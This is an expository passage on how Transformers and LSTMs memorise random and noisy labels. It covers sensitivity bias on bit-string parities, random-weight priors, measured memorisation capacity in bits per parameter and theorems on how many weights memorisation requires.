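This agrees with Bhattamishra and colleagues' results from training on true labels. On SST and on IMDB, a dataset of longer film reviews, both architectures learned low-sensitivity functions first, and sensitivity rose during training. If networks generally learn in this order, they would fit true labels well early in training and random labels only much later.

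That explanation is plausible but untested, because Bhattamishra and colleagues do not report how sensitivity changed while the networks were learning the random SST labels. The simpler account suggested by Bathula and Joshi's gradient measurements on images also predicts a slowdown, and both accounts may well be right. An adjustment that teaches the network that "dull" is negative helps with every phrase containing the word when the labels are true, but with only about half of them when the labels are random.

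The sensitivity account also predicts that random labels should slow Transformers down more than LSTMs, if Transformers tend to learn less sensitive functions. It's unclear whether they have this tendency on text. Bhattamishra and colleagues found it on bit strings but not on SST or IMDB, whereas *Simplicity Bias of Transformers to Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (2024) reports that Transformers are less sensitive than LSTMs on language tasks too.

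On the real SST labels, at least, the networks that Bhattamishra and colleagues trained tended to have a larger generalisation gap if they were more sensitive, meaning that their predictions changed more often when words were replaced. RoBERTa, a Transformer pretrained on a large amount of text, had lower sensitivity and better test accuracy than the networks trained from scratch. So sensitivity can distinguish between networks that all belong to classes with useless Rademacher bounds.

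### An LSTM that did not fit its random labels

A more recent experiment had a different outcome for an LSTM. In the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained three networks on true and random labels. A four-layer perceptron and VGG-16, a convolutional network, classified CIFAR-10 images, and an LSTM learned speech recognition from LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech with transcripts.

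The perceptron reached zero training error on both sets of labels. The LSTM did not fit the random labels perfectly, even though Yunis extended its training from 50 epochs to 200. Yunis explains that the network lacked the capacity to memorise the data.

That could be true without contradicting the film-review result, because the speech task may require far more memorisation. An SST label is one bit, so all 67,349 labels come to about 8 kilobytes. A speech recogniser has to produce a whole transcript. Yunis does not specify how the random transcripts were made, but if they were random letters, a 100-letter transcript would contain about 470 bits, as many as the labels of 470 film-review phrases.

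The training settings may also be a cause. Yunis kept the learning rate constant in the random-label experiments, on the grounds that Zhang and colleagues had shrunk theirs towards zero and that networks fit random labels only late in training. The perceptron trained at a rate of 0.001 for 300 epochs, and VGG-16 at 0.01 without weight decay.

The thesis is inconsistent, however, about how the LSTM was trained. The main text describes a constant learning rate for all the random-label runs, but the appendix says that the LSTM kept its earlier settings, which included weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that falls to zero by the end of training. If the appendix is right, the learning rate may have become too small for the LSTM to finish memorising the labels, or weight decay may have hindered memorisation.

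Yunis does not report results for a larger LSTM or a run without weight decay, either of which would help separate these explanations. The failure is only weak evidence of low capacity, as is any poor fit to random labels.

Becker and colleagues also cite limited capacity in explaining an experiment with a vision Transformer. They trained the model on ImageNet with the true labels and added the same kind of random-label output layer they used on CIFAR-100. By the end of training, this layer predicted the random labels correctly for about 70% of the images. It failed on the features of an untrained network, so the information about individual images must have come from training. Features from the first layer were almost useless for predicting the random labels, and accuracy rose with depth.

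Becker and colleagues suggest that the figure stopped at 70% because the Transformer was too small to memorise the whole dataset, and point out that its accuracy on the true training labels also levelled off, at about 93%. But the Transformer was learning the true labels, which doesn't require making every image identifiable. The 70% is better read as the amount the network memorised while learning those labels than as the most it could memorise.

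### How random labels change the weights

Yunis was mainly interested in how the networks' weights differ after training on true and random labels. A layer's weights form a matrix, and any matrix is a sum of simple components, each of which responds to one direction in the input and produces one direction in the output. The strength of each component is called a *singular value*. If a few components are much stronger than the rest, the layer's operation is close to a simpler one that uses only those few.

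Yunis measures this with an *effective rank*. Dividing each singular value $\sigma_i$ by their total gives shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, and the effective rank is the entropy of these shares,

$$-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

which Yunis then divides by the matrix's ordinary rank, so that layers of different sizes can be compared. For a matrix with four equal singular values, this comes to about 0.35 with natural logarithms. If one component has 97% of the total and the other three have 1% each, it falls to about 0.04.

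In all three networks, the middle layers had a lower effective rank after training on true labels than after training on random ones. Yunis suggests that this reflects structure shared by the examples in each true class. Photographs of dogs have features in common, so the network can use a few strong components to classify many of them. With random labels, it can't rely on shared features in this way.

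With true labels, the strongest output directions of one middle layer also lined up with the strongest input directions of the next and stayed aligned throughout training, whereas with random labels this alignment appeared early and then faded. The effect was clearest in the perceptron and weaker in VGG-16 and the LSTM.

The perceptron provides the best evidence here because it fitted both sets of labels completely. The LSTM comparison is between a network that had learned its task and one that hadn't finished. Effective rank generally fell during training in Yunis's other experiments, so incomplete training might explain some of the LSTM's higher rank. Yunis averaged the results over three runs and says the variation between them was generally small.

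Unlike Rademacher complexity, these measurements differ between true and random labels, but on their own they establish only a correlation. Low rank might limit memorisation, or the weights might have low rank because there is little to memorise.

*Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) tests the first possibility by directly reducing the rank of the changes that training makes to the weights. The experiments fine-tune BERT, a Transformer pretrained on a large amount of text, on data in which 10% to 60% of the labels have been replaced with random ones. One training method penalises the sum of the singular values of the change in each weight matrix, which favours low-rank changes. The other penalises the squared size of the change, which does not strongly favour low rank.

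The low-rank penalty gave higher average accuracy on every dataset and at every noise level, by up to 4.59 percentage points at 60% noise. On MNIST, a related penalty on the weights themselves gave an advantage of up to 17.78 points, and the networks memorised fewer of the corrupted labels. This is some evidence that rank affects memorisation, but all the networks trained for a fixed length of time, so the penalty may only have delayed memorisation.

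## Transformers and LSTMs on bit strings with random and noisy labels

The film-review experiment shows that Transformers and LSTMs can both fit random labels, but not whether they do so with similar functions. Bit strings are better suited to testing this because flipping any bit gives another valid input, and the researcher knows the rule behind the labels, if there is one. Bhattamishra and colleagues ran most of their experiments on bit strings.

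### Sensitivity

A Boolean function $f$ takes a string $x$ of $n$ bits and returns $+1$ or $-1$. Let $x^{\oplus i}$ be the same string with its $i$-th bit flipped. In symbols, its sensitivity is

$$S(f)=\Pr_{x,i}\left[f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\right],$$

where $x$ is a uniformly random string and $i$ a uniformly random position.

*Parity* returns $+1$ if the number of ones in the string is even and $-1$ if it is odd. Flipping any bit changes the count by one, so the output always changes and $S=1$, the highest possible value. A *dictator* function copies a single bit, for example by returning $+1$ whenever the first bit is 1. Its output changes only if that bit is flipped, so $S=1/n$, or 0.025 for 40 bits.

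A *sparse parity* is the parity of a few chosen bits. When 4 of 40 bits are chosen, its sensitivity is $4/40=0.1$.

$S$ is an average over all strings, whereas the *maximum sensitivity* is the largest number of bits in any one string that would each change the output if flipped alone. It is 40 for parity on 40 bits, 4 for the sparse parity and 1 for a dictator.

### Random labels on 1,000 strings

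Bhattamishra and colleagues drew 1,000 random strings of 40 bits and gave each a coin-flip label. They made 20 such datasets and did 100 runs with Transformers and 100 with LSTMs that had a similar number of weights. They trained every network until it reached zero training error and estimated its sensitivity after each epoch.

Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures, but the Transformers ended at much lower values than the LSTMs. The Transformers also had lower sensitivity in a second set of runs, with 100 trained models on each of 15 datasets.

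The labels can't account for this difference. There are about 1.1 trillion strings of 40 bits, and the chance that at least one pair among the 1,000 training strings differs in exactly one bit is about 1 in 55,000. A typical dataset therefore has no such neighbouring pairs, unlike SST, which has many near-duplicate phrases. The trained network's sensitivity depends entirely on how it labels strings outside the training set.

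However, a network can memorise its training labels and still have low sensitivity. For example, a lookup table that returns $+1$ for every string except the 500 or so training strings labelled $-1$ fits all 1,000 labels. Its sensitivity is about one in a billion, because hardly any random string is an exception or one bit flip away from one. Its maximum sensitivity is 40, because flipping any bit of an exception changes the output.

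### Noisy labels on a sparse parity

In the next experiments, Bhattamishra and colleagues labelled 30,000 training strings of 40 bits with the parity of 4 fixed positions, then flipped between 5% and 20% of the labels at random. They left the labels of the 10,000 validation strings correct.

There are 91,390 ways to choose 4 positions out of 40, and the data are easily enough to identify the right one. With 20% of the labels flipped, the correct choice agrees with about 80% of the training labels and every other choice with about 50%. Finding the correct choice is computationally hard because a choice with only three of the four positions right still shows no correlation with the label, so partial progress can't guide the search. For gradient-based methods, the number of steps is known to grow at least as fast as $n$ raised to a power proportional to the number of relevant bits.

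The Transformers' training accuracy settled at the share of correct labels, about 90% when 10% were flipped, and their accuracy on the validation strings was perfect. The true rule would get the same scores because it matches every correct label and none of the flipped ones, so at this point the Transformers had not memorised any flipped labels.

The LSTMs reached 100% training accuracy, including on the flipped labels, but stayed near 50% on new strings. The same happened when all the training labels were correct. So on this task the LSTMs did no better on new strings than they would have with random labels, even though a rule existed and the data were enough to identify it. Dropout and weight penalties slowed the fitting but didn't prevent overfitting, and stronger regularisation stopped the LSTMs from fitting the training data at all.

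Other sparse functions gave similar results. One test used random functions of 5 bits out of 50, with 10% of the labels flipped. The Transformers generalised perfectly on all ten datasets, while the LSTMs fitted all the training labels but scored below 75% on new strings.

None of this means that Transformers can't memorise. With only 1,000 examples of the sparse parity they overfitted in every run, though as few as 2,500 correctly labelled examples could be enough for them to learn the rule. Even with noisy labels and plenty of data, some Transformers began to fit the flipped labels when training continued long after they had learned the rule. (Some runs also showed grokking, with validation accuracy improving only well after training accuracy had started to rise.)

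The contrast between the architectures also depends on string length. At 20 bits, both could learn a 4-bit sparse parity. At 40 bits, the LSTMs failed, and careless tuning is unlikely to be the reason, as the search for working settings took about 400 hours of GPU time. At 100 bits with 5 relevant positions, Bhattamishra and colleagues could not get good results from Transformers either.

### Full parity, where the LSTM wins

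When the label was the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs generalised well across a range of settings, while Transformers struggled even to fit the training data.

A network that reads one bit at a time can compute full parity with a single bit of memory, which records whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. For a sparse parity, it must also track its position to know which bits count. A Transformer finds sparse parity easier than full parity, because attention can pick out the four relevant positions directly, while full parity requires combining all 40.

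Bhattamishra and colleagues combined both tasks in one dataset of 15,000 strings of 30 bits. If the first bit was 1, the label was the full parity, and if it was 0, the label was a sparse parity of 4 bits. The LSTMs reached 100% training accuracy. Their validation accuracy was almost perfect on full parity and 50% on sparse parity. The Transformers' training accuracy levelled off at around 75%. Their validation accuracy was almost perfect on sparse parity and 50% on full parity.

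Each LSTM had therefore learned a rule for half of its data and memorised the other half. Whether a network memorises labels depends on whether they follow a rule and how well that rule suits the architecture.

### Random weights as a prior

One explanation for these differences starts before training. If someone draws a network's weights at random, the network computes some function, and certain functions turn up far more often than others. Let $P(f)$ be the probability of drawing weights that compute $f$. Now suppose they keep drawing until they find a network that fits a training set $S$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it computes $f$ is

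$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

if $f$ fits the training set, and zero otherwise. $P(S)$ is the total probability of all the functions that fit. If two functions both fit and one has a thousand times the prior probability of the other, it is a thousand times as likely to be the result.

Bhattamishra and colleagues compared the priors by measuring the sensitivity of randomly initialised networks, mostly on strings of 20 bits. With weights drawn uniformly between $-10$ and $10$, the Transformers were heavily concentrated at very low sensitivity and the LSTMs much less so. They also drew 10 million small LSTMs and 10 million Transformers and checked whether any computed parity on strings of 5 bits. None of the Transformers did, but about one LSTM in 30,000 did, which is more than 60,000 times the rate for functions drawn uniformly.

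This agrees with the results on full parity, but training does not normally start from weights as large as 10. With Xavier initialisation, a standard scheme that scales the weights to the width of the network, both architectures had low sensitivity, and the Transformers' was only somewhat lower. The networks trained on random labels started from weights of this kind, so their priors differed less between architectures than the large-weight comparison suggests.

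The argument also depends on training behaving roughly like repeated random drawing. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) provide the main evidence for this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same data, stopped each at zero training error, and counted how often each pattern of test predictions appeared. They then estimated the posterior probability of the same patterns with a Gaussian process that approximates a very wide network. The observed frequencies correlated closely with the estimated probabilities, although the posterior varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude.

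Mingard and colleagues list only fully connected networks, convolutional networks and LSTMs, so applying the result to Transformers is an extrapolation. They also found smaller differences that depend on the optimiser, batch size and learning rate. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), which includes an earlier comparison on a Boolean target, also discusses possible cases where SGD diverges from random sampling.

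Neural networks do not automatically have a prior that favours simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and Hartmann (2024) examined networks with random weights and found that this preference depends on components such as ReLUs, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation, all of which transformers contain. Networks built from other components can favour complex functions.

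### Why sensitive functions are hard for Transformers

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the bias to how attention combines information. When attention spreads over $n$ positions, flipping one bit shifts the average by only about $1/n$. The network has to magnify these shifts if each bit is to be able to reverse the output. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides a vector by its standard deviation, which may be tiny, but the division also magnifies small errors in the weights.

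They prove that this sensitivity to weight changes is unavoidable. For long enough inputs, randomly perturbing the weights of a sufficiently wide Transformer with outputs between $-1$ and $1$ produces an expected squared change in the output of at least about $S/2$, however small the perturbation. For full parity, $S$ is 1, so the solutions are isolated points that training can easily miss. For a sparse parity of 4 bits, $S=4/n$ shrinks towards zero as the input grows, so the bound no longer implies that training is hard. Both cases match the experimental results.

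A newer theorem makes the prior itself precise but does not separate the two tasks. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, look at strings where no single flip changes the output. They prove that a Transformer with random weights, width $D$ and $L$ layers has, with probability 1, at least

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

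such strings once the input length $N$ is large enough. (The proof leaves out the small constant that practical versions of layer normalisation add to avoid dividing by zero.) Full parity has no strings of this kind, so at large lengths its prior probability is zero, and no amount of training data can raise a posterior above zero if the prior is zero.

The same is true of sparse parities and dictators, because flipping a relevant bit always changes the output. Yet Transformers learn both. Kövér and colleagues themselves trained Transformers successfully on the first-bit dictator, and explain that the theorem applies only to sufficiently long inputs. For a two-layer Transformer of width 128, a size that Bhattamishra and colleagues used for the 40-bit sparse parity, the formula would give about $10^{43}$ strings, but only about $10^{12}$ 40-bit strings exist. The theorem can't apply to this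 network until the input has at least about 200 bits.

Random Transformers are still biased towards low sensitivity, and not just because many functions have low sensitivity. Kövér and colleagues calculate that only about 63% of Boolean functions have at least one string of the required kind. Their trained Transformers also remained biased towards low sensitivity.

### A generalisation bound from sensitivity

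Low-sensitivity functions form a smaller class than all the functions an architecture can represent, so they should have a tighter generalisation bound. Bhattamishra and colleagues derive such a bound from maximum sensitivity. They use an earlier theorem that if a function has maximum sensitivity at most $k$, its values on all strings within $2k$ bit flips of any one string determine its values everywhere.

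Suppose there are $B$ strings within that distance. Each can have one of two labels, so the class has at most $2^B$ functions. A class needs at least $2^d$ functions to shatter $d$ inputs, so its VC dimension is at most $B$. For 40 bits and a maximum sensitivity of 4, as in the sparse parity experiment,

$$B=\sum_{i=0}^{8}\binom{40}{i}=100{,}146{,}724.$$

The training set had 30,000 examples, but it would take about 3.7 billion to bring the VC allowance down to 0.5. So the bound is vacuous even where the Transformer makes no errors on new strings.

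The figure of 100 million is only an upper limit on the VC dimension. A smaller class containing the same function gives a much tighter bound on its error. At most $91{,}390\times2^{16}$, or about 6 billion, functions depend on just 4 of the 40 bits. By the formula for finite classes, this class has a Rademacher complexity of at most 0.039. If a function in it fits 30,000 correct labels perfectly, its true error is at most about 4.6%, at 95% confidence.

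This guarantee covers a Transformer that computes one of these functions, even though the architecture can compute many others. Applying it requires first showing that the trained network depends on only 4 bits. No theorem here shows that training leads to such a function.

The random-label experiment measured average sensitivity, but a low average is not enough for the sensitivity bound to apply. The lookup table, for example, has an average sensitivity near zero and a maximum of 40.

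### Whether the bias explains the success on sparse parity

Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the low-sensitivity bias does not explain why Transformers generalise on sparse parities, though they think the two may be related. They suspect that Transformers learn sparse parities by a mechanism like the one known for feedforward networks, but the details are unclear. They also don't know why the LSTMs overfit.

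The lookup table is a good reason to agree with them. For 30,000 training strings it needs about 15,000 exceptions, which gives it a sensitivity of roughly 0.00000003, compared with 0.1 for the true rule. If training always produced the least sensitive function that fits the labels, it would produce the table and memorise everything. The overfitted LSTMs were nothing like this table, because they were much more sensitive than the true rule. The outcome seems to depend on which functions an architecture reaches easily, which sensitivity only partly describes.

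A variation on the task also gave evidence against the hypothesis. Bhattamishra and colleagues inserted meaningless symbols between the bits, so that the inputs varied in length while the label still depended on a few bits. Transformers and LSTMs then performed similarly, generalising on short inputs but failing on sparse parity when the inputs were longer than about 40 symbols. The Transformers did better only when the lengths hardly varied.

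*Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the bias affects what Transformers learn. The paper adds noise to the inputs instead of the labels. Peters, Deng and colleagues computed each label from a clean string, flipped each bit of the string with some probability, and trained the network on the noisy strings with the original labels. They then tested on clean strings whether the network had learned the original function.

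Transformers did well on sparse parity and on majority functions of an odd number of bits, which return 1 when most of the relevant bits are 1. On the majority functions, the median of 300 Transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. But these functions are unusual, because applying the original function to the noisy string is also the best way to predict the label.

For most functions, the best predictor is simpler than the function itself. Suppose a function returns 1 only if three particular bits are all 1, and noise flips each bit with probability 0.3. When those three bits are all 1 in the noisy string, the chance that they were all 1 in the clean string is only $0.7^3$, or 34%. Always answering 0 is wrong 12.5% of the time, while applying the true function to the noisy string is wrong about 16% of the time. A network that minimises its error on such data will therefore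 learn to answer 0 regardless of the input.

Across 3,200 random functions of 5 to 8 bits, Transformers typically came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings and failed on clean ones. Any good learner might do the same, so this result alone does not prove a bias. Peters and colleagues therefore constructed a case in which the true function and a much less sensitive one predict the noisy data almost equally well. The Transformers converged on the less sensitive function. When the training objective also rewarded sensitivity, Transformers could learn the true function, but only if the reward was neither too weak nor too strong. The LSTMs also failed on this task, by memorising the training data.

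### From bit strings to text

Whether the bias extends to language is unsettled. Bhattamishra and colleagues did not find it on SST or IMDB, but Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues did find it on language tasks in their 2024 paper, since published as *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (2025).

Vasudeva and colleagues trained a Transformer and an LSTM with the same number of layers from scratch to judge whether two sentences (the MRPC dataset) or two questions (the larger QQP dataset) mean the same thing. They measured sensitivity by adding random noise to the vector for one word or word fragment at a time and counting how often the prediction changed. On MRPC, sensitivity was 0.15 for the LSTM and 0.002 for the Transformer. On QQP, it was 0.09 for the LSTM and 0.03 for the Transformer.

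Using noise instead of word replacement doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Bhattamishra and colleagues also tried adding noise to word vectors on SST, with the same variance of 15. But Vasudeva and colleagues first rescaled the vectors to a standard size. Without that step, the same noise disturbs a network less if its word vectors are larger, so which architecture appears more sensitive can depend on vector size. The datasets also differ, and neither group measured sensitivity on the other's, so it is unclear whether the method or the task explains the disagreement.

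## How much arbitrary information a Transformer can store

A network that fits 67,349 coin-flip labels has stored at least 67,349 bits, but it may be able to store many more. Researchers can look for the limit by adding random data until the network can no longer fit it all, or by proving how few weights a network needs to fit a given amount of data. The two approaches give very different answers, mainly because the theorems allow weights with far more digits than anyone uses in training.

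### Measuring capacity in bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on strings of random tokens. A token is normally a word or part of a word, but here it was one of 2,048 arbitrary symbols. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn independently and uniformly, so encoding a string takes $64\times\log_2 2048=704$ bits.

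A language model gives a probability for each next token, and a standard compression method can turn a string of probability $p$ into a code of about $-\log_2 p$ bits. The number of bits that a trained model saves is the amount it has memorised:

$$\text{bits memorised}=NS\log_2 V+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(x_i),$$

where $N$ is the number of strings, $S$ their length, $V$ the number of symbols and $p(x_i)$ the model's probability for string $i$. If a model gives every correct token in a string a probability of 1/2, the string takes 64 bits instead of 704, and the model has memorised 640 bits of it. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so all the savings come from information about those particular strings.

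The models had between 100,000 and 20 million weights. They memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the number of memorised bits rose to a plateau and stayed there, and the height of the plateau was roughly proportional to the number of weights, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 10 million weights can memorise about 51,000 of the strings. (Individual models varied more than the headline figure suggests, from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter.)

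The plateau measures effective capacity, the most that this training procedure achieved. Morris and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on what the architecture could hold, because gradient descent may miss better settings of the weights. They don't expect longer training to add much, since one of their larger models stored nearly the same total on most datasets. That model was still below the plateau on the two largest datasets, of 4 and 8 million strings, but it had seen each string only about 500 and 250 times, respectively.

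The precision of the weights made surprisingly little difference. Most of the models used 16-bit weights. When Morris and colleagues repeated the runs with 32-bit weights, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Doubling the storage increased memorisation by 9%, so something other than precision must limit how much training can store.

At these rates, large models could memorise only a small fraction of their training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. It could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, or 0.05% of that text, if the rate of 3.6 bits per parameter holds for a model 400 times larger than the largest in the random-string experiment.

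### Recurrent networks

For LSTMs and other recurrent networks, the main measurements are older. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave each network a random string of bits as input and trained it to output a random binary label a few steps later. If a network gets a share $p$ of $b$ labels right, the information it has stored is

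$$b\left[1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right]\text{ bits}.$$

The information stored is zero at 50% accuracy and $b$ bits at 100%. At 99% it is about $0.92b$, so a network that fits the film-review labels to 99% has stored about 62,000 bits.

Capacity was again roughly proportional to the number of weights, across several orders of magnitude. The networks stored between 3 and 6 bits per parameter, averaging about 5. LSTMs stored slightly less than plain recurrent networks without gates. Collins and colleagues conclude that LSTMs do better in practice because they are much easier to train.

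The two averages don't establish that LSTMs hold more than Transformers. Collins and colleagues took the best result from more than 1,000 training runs at each network size, with an automatic tuner choosing both the settings and the number of labels. Morris and colleagues describe no comparable search. The tasks also differ, since the LSTMs output a single bit per input, while the Transformers have to predict every token of a string.

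Little has been proved about recurrent networks. Collins and colleagues cite one relevant theorem, by Koiran and Sontag (1998), which gives an upper limit on their VC dimension. The limit grows in proportion to the number of steps the network runs for, but the measured capacity levelled off after a few steps, so the theorem is a poor guide to what training achieves.

### How many weights the film-review labels need

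At 3.6 bits per parameter, storing the 67,349 random labels on SST would take about 19,000 weights. At the 5 bits per parameter that Collins and colleagues measured, an LSTM would need about 13,500. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.785 bits per parameter for small Transformers trained on random labels. At that rate, the labels would need about 86,000 weights, which is still only about 4% of the roughly 2.2 million weights in SST word vectors of width 128.

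These estimates are rough, though, as the more than fourfold gap between the two Transformer figures suggests. The lower rate comes from networks with at most about 21,000 weights, trained with dropout and strong weight decay, both of which hinder memorisation. It is also the most those networks stored across a limited range of dataset sizes, and they might have stored more with other training settings. The higher rate comes from a task in which the model must predict every token of the input, so each string provides 704 bits to learn. A film-review phrase provides only one bit, and the network must first distinguish the phrase from thousands of near-copies.

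Because of the vocabulary alone, a working Transformer for SST would probably need well over 19,000 weights. There are about 17,000 different words, so a table that stores just one number per word would take up most of the 19,000. The table's weights also aren't interchangeable, because the vector for a rare word can help to memorise only the few phrases that contain it.

Capacity measurements can also be used to estimate how much data a VC bound needs to be useful. Suppose a network can fit five random labels per weight almost perfectly, as the recurrent networks did. This implies a VC dimension of at least 17% of the number of labels, or about 0.85 per weight. The VC allowance falls below 0.5 only when the VC dimension is less than about 2.7% of the number of examples, which here requires at least 31 examples per weight. For a sentiment classifier with 2.2 million weights, that is about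 70 million phrases, a thousand times as many as SST has.

### Real text and double descent

A model can save bits on real text either by remembering that particular text or by learning English. Morris and colleagues separate the two with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. They define *unintended memorisation* as the number of bits the trained model saves beyond what the reference model saves, and *generalisation* as the rest of the information the trained model has about the text.

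Suppose a sentence takes 1,000 bits to write down with no model, 200 bits with the reference model and 150 with the trained model. The trained model saves 850 bits, of which 50 are unintended memorisation and 800 are generalisation. Without this split, a model that correctly answers "What is $2^{100}$?" would seem to have memorised the answer even if it had worked it out.

The split between unintended memorisation and generalisation depends on the reference model. Morris and colleagues used both a model of the same size trained on all the data and a stronger "oracle", the model that compressed the evaluation text best. Measured against the oracle, unintended memorisation rose as the training set grew, then fell as the smaller model began to generalise.

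Test loss followed a pattern called *double descent*, in which error on new data gets worse and then improves again. Researchers usually see it when they make a network larger, but here the models stayed the same size while the dataset grew. Test loss rose as the information in the training text approached the model's capacity, and fell rapidly once it exceeded that capacity. Morris and colleagues had measured both quantities in bits, so they could compare them directly.

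They suggest that a model that can no longer store each example separately has to share information between examples. For example, a model with a million weights can hold about 3.6 million bits. If the training text contains 2 million bits, the model can store all of it, and learning general patterns would not reduce the training loss further. A text of 3.6 million bits would fill the model's capacity, and with 36 million bits, the model could store only a tenth of the text separately. A pattern that takes 1,000 bits to store but saves one bit on each of 100,000 sequences is then a much better use of capacity than storing individual examples.

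This explains why the turning point should be near capacity, which is where it was measured. But the experiment didn't test the mechanism, and Morris and colleagues call it only "one theory". Running out of capacity may force a network to find patterns, but it can't be the only reason networks generalise. Zhang and colleagues' Inception network had enough capacity to memorise random labels for all of CIFAR-10, yet it generalised well from the true ones.

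Morris and colleagues also tested whether the models could complete training texts word for word. With very small training sets, the models reproduced every text from its first 32 tokens. As the training set grew, the success rate fell until it almost exactly matched the rate on texts the model had never seen. At that point, reproducing a training text is no longer evidence of having memorised it. (They had removed duplicates with great care. A text that appears many times in the training data may be easier to extract.)

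### What the theorems count

Some proofs of memorisation capacity for Transformers require a number of weights proportional to the amount of data, while others require only its square root. These results are compatible because the proofs count different things.

*Provable Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kim, Kim and Mozafari, 2023) and *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2025) study how many weights a Transformer needs to output the right label for each sequence. *Upper and lower memory capacity bounds of transformers for next-token prediction* (Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis, 2024) requires the model to match a whole probability distribution over next tokens. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre, 2025) studies how much a Transformer can store without feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

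In the table, $N$ is the number of sequences, $n$ their length, $d$ the length of a word vector and $\omega$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The first two rows leave out logarithmic factors.

| Theorem | What the model must output | Weights that are enough | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | One label per sequence | about $d+n+\sqrt N$ | Word vectors well separated; many layers |
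| Kajitsuka and Sato | One label per sequence | about $d+\sqrt N$ | Word vectors well separated; one attention layer |
| Madden and colleagues | Next-token probabilities per sequence | about $N\omega$ | Weights of unlimited precision; one layer |
| Dana and colleagues | The right next token per sequence | about $8N+4\omega+2n$ | One layer, attention only |

The separation condition requires different word vectors to be at least some minimum distance apart and none to be too long. A square-root result needs some condition like this, because a network needs at least $(N-1)/2$ weights to memorise every possible set of $N$ distinct points, however close together they are (Sontag 1997, cited by Kajitsuka and Sato). The condition is mild for text, because a vocabulary is a fixed list of words. But both square-root theorems treat the word vectors as given. Kajitsuka and Sato note that if the network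 has to store its own table of word vectors, the number of weights it needs also depends on vocabulary size.

Madden and colleagues' result requires far more weights because the model must match whole probability distributions exactly. The probabilities of $\omega$ tokens add up to 1, so $\omega-1$ of them can vary freely. For $N$ sequences, the model must match $N(\omega-1)$ numbers, and a model with fewer adjustable weights can't match every combination. A model with 100 million weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can therefore match arbitrary distributions for at most about 2,000 sequences. Even with only two possible outputs, it needs at least one weight per sequence. The requirement for a classifier is much looser, since its score only has to be on the correct side of zero.

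Their proof that this number of weights is also roughly enough is short. For almost any choice of word and position vectors, attention turns each sequence into a different non-zero number. A feed-forward layer with $N$ units can turn $N$ such numbers into $N$ linearly independent vectors. Solving a system of linear equations then gives the output weights, much as in the $2n+d$ construction for image inputs. The argument also works if a weighted average of the word vectors replaces attention.

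Dana and colleagues prove that one attention layer with $H$ heads of size $d_h$ can store at least $Hd_h+d$ associations between a sequence and its next token. A head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel. Their theorem covers sequences of any length, whereas an earlier one gave a slightly smaller number and only covered sequences of up to $d$ tokens. The figure of $8N$ comes from word vectors with two numbers each. For the SST labels, the formula gives about 610,000 weights spread over about 34,000 heads, which is impractical.

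The theorem gives a lower bound on capacity, and trained networks exceed it. Dana and colleagues trained attention-only Transformers to memorise a next token for each of the 2,500 possible pairs of 50 tokens. With 20 heads of size 10 and word vectors of length 10, the theorem guarantees that a network can memorise at least 210 pairs. This bound grows in proportion to head size, but the trained networks' accuracy grew with the square of head size. The theorem is therefore a poor estimate of what attention can store, although it correctly predicts a linear increase with the number of heads.

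### Storing labels with a square-root number of weights

Kajitsuka and Sato's construction shows how so few weights can be enough. Feed-forward layers process each word separately, one attention layer averages the results, and more feed-forward layers look up the label.

The first part turns every word into a number, and averaging then gives the whole phrase a number that identifies it. Suppose "good" becomes 1, "bad" becomes 10 and "not" becomes 100. The total for "not bad" is 110 and the total for "not good" is 101. As long as no word occurs more than nine times in a phrase, the digits of the total record how often each word occurs. (The theorem assumes that all sequences have the same length, so averages work as well as totals.)

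With 17,000 words, this scheme would need numbers with 17,000 digits. To avoid this, Kajitsuka and Sato first show that counting at most $N$ chosen words is always enough to tell $N$ phrases apart. They then replace the powers of ten with smaller numbers that still keep the $N$ totals well separated.

Totals ignore word order, so "funny, not sad" and "sad, not funny" would get the same number. The theorem therefore requires two sequences with the same words and the same last word to have the same label, a condition that random labels would sometimes violate. Kim and colleagues' version removes this restriction by adding a vector for each position, so that a word's contribution to the total depends on where it appears.

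The last part is a compressed lookup table, a technique both papers take from earlier work on feed-forward networks by Vardi and colleagues. Suppose nine phrases have the identifying numbers 12, 15, 31, 40, 58, 62, 77, 83 and 90. The network sorts them into three groups of three. For the middle group, it stores 405862, which strings together the identifying numbers, and 100, which does the same for their labels (1 for positive, 0 for negative).

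Given the phrase numbered 58, the network first finds that 58 belongs to the middle group and retrieves 405862 and 100. It then extracts the first entry from each, 40 and 1. Since 40 isn't 58, it moves to the next pair, 58 and 0. Here the 58 matches, so the network outputs 0, a negative label.

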